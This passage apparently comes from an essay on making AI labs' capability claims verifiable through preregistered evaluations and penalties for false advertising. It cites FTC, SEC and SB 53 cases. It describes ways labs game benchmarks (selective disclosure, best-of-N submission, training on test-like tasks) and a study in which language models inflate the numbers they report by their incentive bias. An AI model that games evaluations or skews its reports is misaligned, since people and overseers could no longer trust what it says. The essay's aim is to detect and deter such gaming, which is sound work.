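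Slow results are less useful to anyone reading about a launch. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review 67 days after the risk report, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Evaluators who already work inside a lab can start earlier, but careful evaluation will still take longer than news coverage. Late results can still hurt a lab's reputation, and they help customers decide whether to believe its next claim.

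Evaluators can also gain from striking findings, which bring attention and donations. METR's chart of rising time horizons is its best-known work and supports a dramatic story about AI progress. One of the chart's main authors has warned readers not to overstate what it shows. In a note on the chart's limitations, METR (2026) explains that many people exaggerate the precision of the measurements, and that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work on its own.

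Such a warning doesn't remove the incentive, but open methods make exaggeration easier to catch. Transformer could criticise the HCAST tasks because METR had disclosed that many of the tasks' solutions were public. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. If another team can repeat a test, readers don't have to decide whether the first evaluator favoured the lab or wanted a dramatic result.

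## Preregistered evaluations and penalties for false claims

Even when outside testers measure a model accurately, the lab can still look at the scores and choose which ones to announce. Preregistration removes that choice by having the lab or its evaluator publish the tests, settings and criteria for success before anyone has seen a result. Penalties apply later, after a company has made a false claim.

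### A specimen for an imaginary launch

Suppose a lab is about to replace its model N-1 with N-2 and wants to claim that N-2 is better at programming. Its preregistration could fit on one page.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version of N-2 that customers can use on launch day, at its default effort setting, against N-1 at its default |
| Test | 1,000 new programming tasks, which an outside evaluator writes and keeps secret until the run |
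| Test setup | The same tools for both models, with at most two hours and $5 per task |
| Attempts | One per task, with a repeat only if a server fails |
| Success threshold | The lab will say "better at programming" only if N-2 leads by at least 5 percentage points |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes both scores within 14 days, whatever they are, even if the lab cancels the launch |
| Changes | Anyone who changes the plan dates and explains the change, and the original stays online |

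The test would cost at most $10,000. If both models could solve about half the tasks, their scores would typically differ by about 2 points through luck, and N-2 would lead by 5 or more only about 1% of the time.

Without the plan, a lab that saw a lead of 3 points could decide that 3 was enough, though an equally good model would lead by that much 9% of the time by chance. It could also run 20 such tests and announce only those that N-2 won by 5 points or more. Even if the two models were equally good, at least one test would meet that threshold more than a fifth of the time. The specimen prevents both moved thresholds and selective disclosure. It also prevents best-of-N submission, because only one version is tested. That version has to be the one on sale, so the lab couldn't announce the score of a system that nobody can buy, as OpenAI did with o3.

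The specimen plan does not prevent training on the test task. The lab knows that the test will consist of programming tasks, so it can train N-2 on thousands of similar ones. If this adds 6 points and the model is otherwise no better than N-1, the lab will clear the threshold without breaking any rules. If the plan is published early, the lab can even use it to decide what to train on. The plan also can't guarantee that the 1,000 tasks resemble customers' work.

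Another difficulty is that a lab can run a public benchmark before "preregistering" it, whereas patients' results don't exist yet when doctors register a trial. This is why the evaluator in the specimen keeps the tasks secret.

### Uses in AI so far

One answer to the timing problem is to register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) examines how researchers who use language models to classify data can keep rewording the prompt until they get the answer they want. It proposes that they register the whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

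The researchers tested this on tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say which scientific reviews from 2020 were AI-written. The right answer was none, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In March 2026 the researchers registered 11 ways of running the tasks. Seven had produced a false finding on the previous model, but only one of those seven did so on the next model, Grok 4.20. Across 20 models, about 73% of the successful manipulations failed to carry over.

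This method works because outside researchers don't control the next model. A lab can't simply copy it, because the lab could train its next model for the registered test.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) preregistered an honesty benchmark based on Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk. A language model is given a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to someone who wants to guess it, but the model's payoff is highest if the guess is too high by a set amount, the bias. The plan covered four models, five levels of bias and three prompts, with 200 numbers for each combination, or 12,000 messages in total.

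The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias, though in theory they should have given vague ranges. A model with a bias of 0.08, for example, would report 0.40 as 0.48. A reader who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true number.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues later added four models and many more messages to their registered plan, and labelled them as additions. They excluded Llama 3.3 from the combined results because 16.4% of its answers had the wrong format, above the registered limit of 10%. Two of the registered methods were faulty. One could never detect more than two ranges. The other read the phrase "Interval 7" as the number 7, so when GPT-5.5 described seven exact ranges in most of its messages, the software counted only two. The team corrected both methods and explained what had gone wrong, and preregistration made these corrections visible.

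Other uses of preregistration are smaller. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, pass marks and judging software before testing three leading models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) registered its plan to audit how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities, including how often they leave out details of the test setup.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Labs following it would state, among other things, which results would have proved their conclusion wrong and whether they registered those conditions in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a similar checklist for people who build evaluations.

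Academics and nonprofit researchers account for most of this short list. No leading lab seems to have preregistered the capability tests for a launch.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine has much longer experience with preregistration. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered the outcome measures before publication for all the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

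Because the trials divide so cleanly at 2000, anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin point out that ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't claim that registration caused the change.

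Among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that measured serious outcomes, such as deaths and heart attacks, the number showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The later trials' greater tendency to measure such outcomes, instead of blood pressure or the width of an artery, therefore doesn't explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin's most persuasive finding is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some heart-related measure that was not the main outcome. If the researchers running those trials had been free to pick their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials could have reported a success.

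Some psychology journals go further and offer registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis held up in 96% of 152 ordinary articles but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. An unbiased success rate of 96% would require nearly all the hypotheses to be true and nearly all the studies to be large enough to confirm them. But researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, so the gap probably overstates the format's effect.

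Research on psychic powers offers a cleaner comparison because, if such powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should look significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 papers in this field, found that 28.4% of the tests in other papers were significant, against 8.4% in registered reports, which is compatible with chance. Differences in topic and date did not explain the gap.

Registering a plan without a journal's advance promise to publish may achieve much less. Positive results appeared in 69% of 193 preregistered psychology studies and 68% of 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, but adjusting for sample size didn't change the result. Journals could still reject disappointing results, and researchers could choose not to submit them. For AI labs, this suggests that the duty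 to publish every result matters at least as much as the plan.

Registration also fails if nobody enforces it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015 against their original plans. It found discrepancies in 58 of them, not counting changes the researchers had disclosed. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Researchers also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

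Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken the auditors between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that planned outcomes are sometimes poorly chosen and that a plan is "not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to let researchers change a plan, but it doesn't justify hiding the change.

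The audit had no comparison group, so it can't show whether trials were better or worse before registration. It also counted trivial and serious discrepancies alike. Still, it suggests that registering a plan for an AI evaluation would help only if someone had time to compare the plan with the launch post.

### Objections from AI practice

Fast release schedules are a weaker objection to preregistration than they seem, because a test that takes years in medicine may take a day in AI, and a lab could reuse one plan for every launch. McCaslin and colleagues note that testers often work under intense time pressure, but a plan written in advance, when there is less pressure, might even save time during testing.

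Labs also want to keep launches secret. A lab could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its plan, as PeerBench's reviewers do with their questions, and reveal the plan on launch day. But it might file ten sealed plans and open only the successful one, so the registry would have to count the sealed plans and open all of them after, say, six months. Where details could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving those details to an independent body and publishing that body's statement.

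A model may keep changing until shortly before its release, so the plan can give a rule for choosing the version, as the specimen does. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) registered a limit on the number of changes to its content-writing system and kept every failed attempt. Once the developers had seen the test data, they could no longer tune the system on it and present the same test as fresh evidence.

Models can also change after release while keeping the same name. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore asks researchers to record the exact version, the date of access, the time allowed and the number of retries. The physics test also used software that stopped the run if the provider's server returned a different model version.

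Some discoveries are unplanned. Lampa (2026), in *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, complains that people who haven't set criteria in advance adapt their expectations to whatever a model produces, but adds that such exploration is a great source of hypotheses. A lab can publish a surprising result and label it as unplanned, but readers may never see the label, as happened with Meta's "experimental" version of Maverick. A mathematical proof needs no preregistration, since anyone can check it.

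### Penalties for false advertising

Preregistration is voluntary, so a lab that expects a bad result can decline it. Penalties can be imposed without a lab's consent, and they make inflated claims more expensive. In the economic models, this higher cost makes claims more informative when readers don't know how badly a lab wants to impress them. To deter false claims, a penalty must exceed the gain from a false claim divided by the chance of being caught. If a false claim earns $10 million and regulators catch one in twenty, the penalty must exceed $200 million.

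Actual sums have been far smaller. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* mentions DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". DoNotPay settled for $193,000.

The FTC's case against Workado most resembles a dispute over a benchmark. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the complaint, it was 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. The FTC also alleged that Workado claimed to use a wide range of training material, when the detector's underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about such a product's effectiveness when it makes the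 claim, and to keep that evidence. A preregistered test would be a good way to meet this standard.

Workado paid no fine. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* explains that the law used in the case doesn't allow monetary penalties for a first violation. Companies can agree to pay in a settlement, but may not have the money. The FTC banned Air AI from marketing business opportunities, saying it had misled small businesses about how much they were likely to earn and how well its product worked. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest.

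A third case, against Growth Cave over false claims about its "AI software", ended in January 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer advertisers an AI-powered "Active Listening" service. The agency has also reversed itself once, setting aside its order against the writing tool Rytr in December 2025, according to Everything-PR.

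None of these cases concerned a leading lab or a benchmark score in a launch post. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement aimed at AI developers, but PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that the statement covers companies that alter their models' outputs to comply with state laws without clearly disclosing it.

Stricter enforcement could also make labs' claims vaguer instead of more accurate. A regulator can disprove "98% accurate" but would have trouble disproving "the new leading model", which courts would probably treat as puffery.

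### Investors and securities filings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalize companies that mislead investors about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had made misleading statements about its voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's finances.

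In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million from investors. They alleged that workers completed the purchases he said AI was making. Like the FTC's cases, the charges concerned whether a product worked as described at all, and none of these cases involved a leading lab's benchmark claim.

A company takes on more legal risk when it sells shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in the spring of 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration document, even if the company didn't know it was false. For other public statements, which can include launch posts, investors generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless and that the false statement cost them money.

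"Materially" means the statement would matter to a reasonable investor. A benchmark score inflated by one point would be unlikely to qualify. A company would face much greater legal risk if it told investors its product could do a job that people were secretly doing.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest AI models. It forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

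SB 53 would cover a false assurance that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but normally not an inflated programming score. The law therefore mainly addresses the temptation to understate a model's capabilities. In principle it could also cover a lab that invented a danger to attract investors, but it exempts warnings that a lab sincerely believed and had reasonable grounds for.

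Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic was earning $30 billion a year in April 2026, so the maximum penalty for one violation would equal about 18 minutes of its revenue. A lawsuit could still worry a lab more than the fine, because the attorney general could demand internal test records that outsiders otherwise never see.
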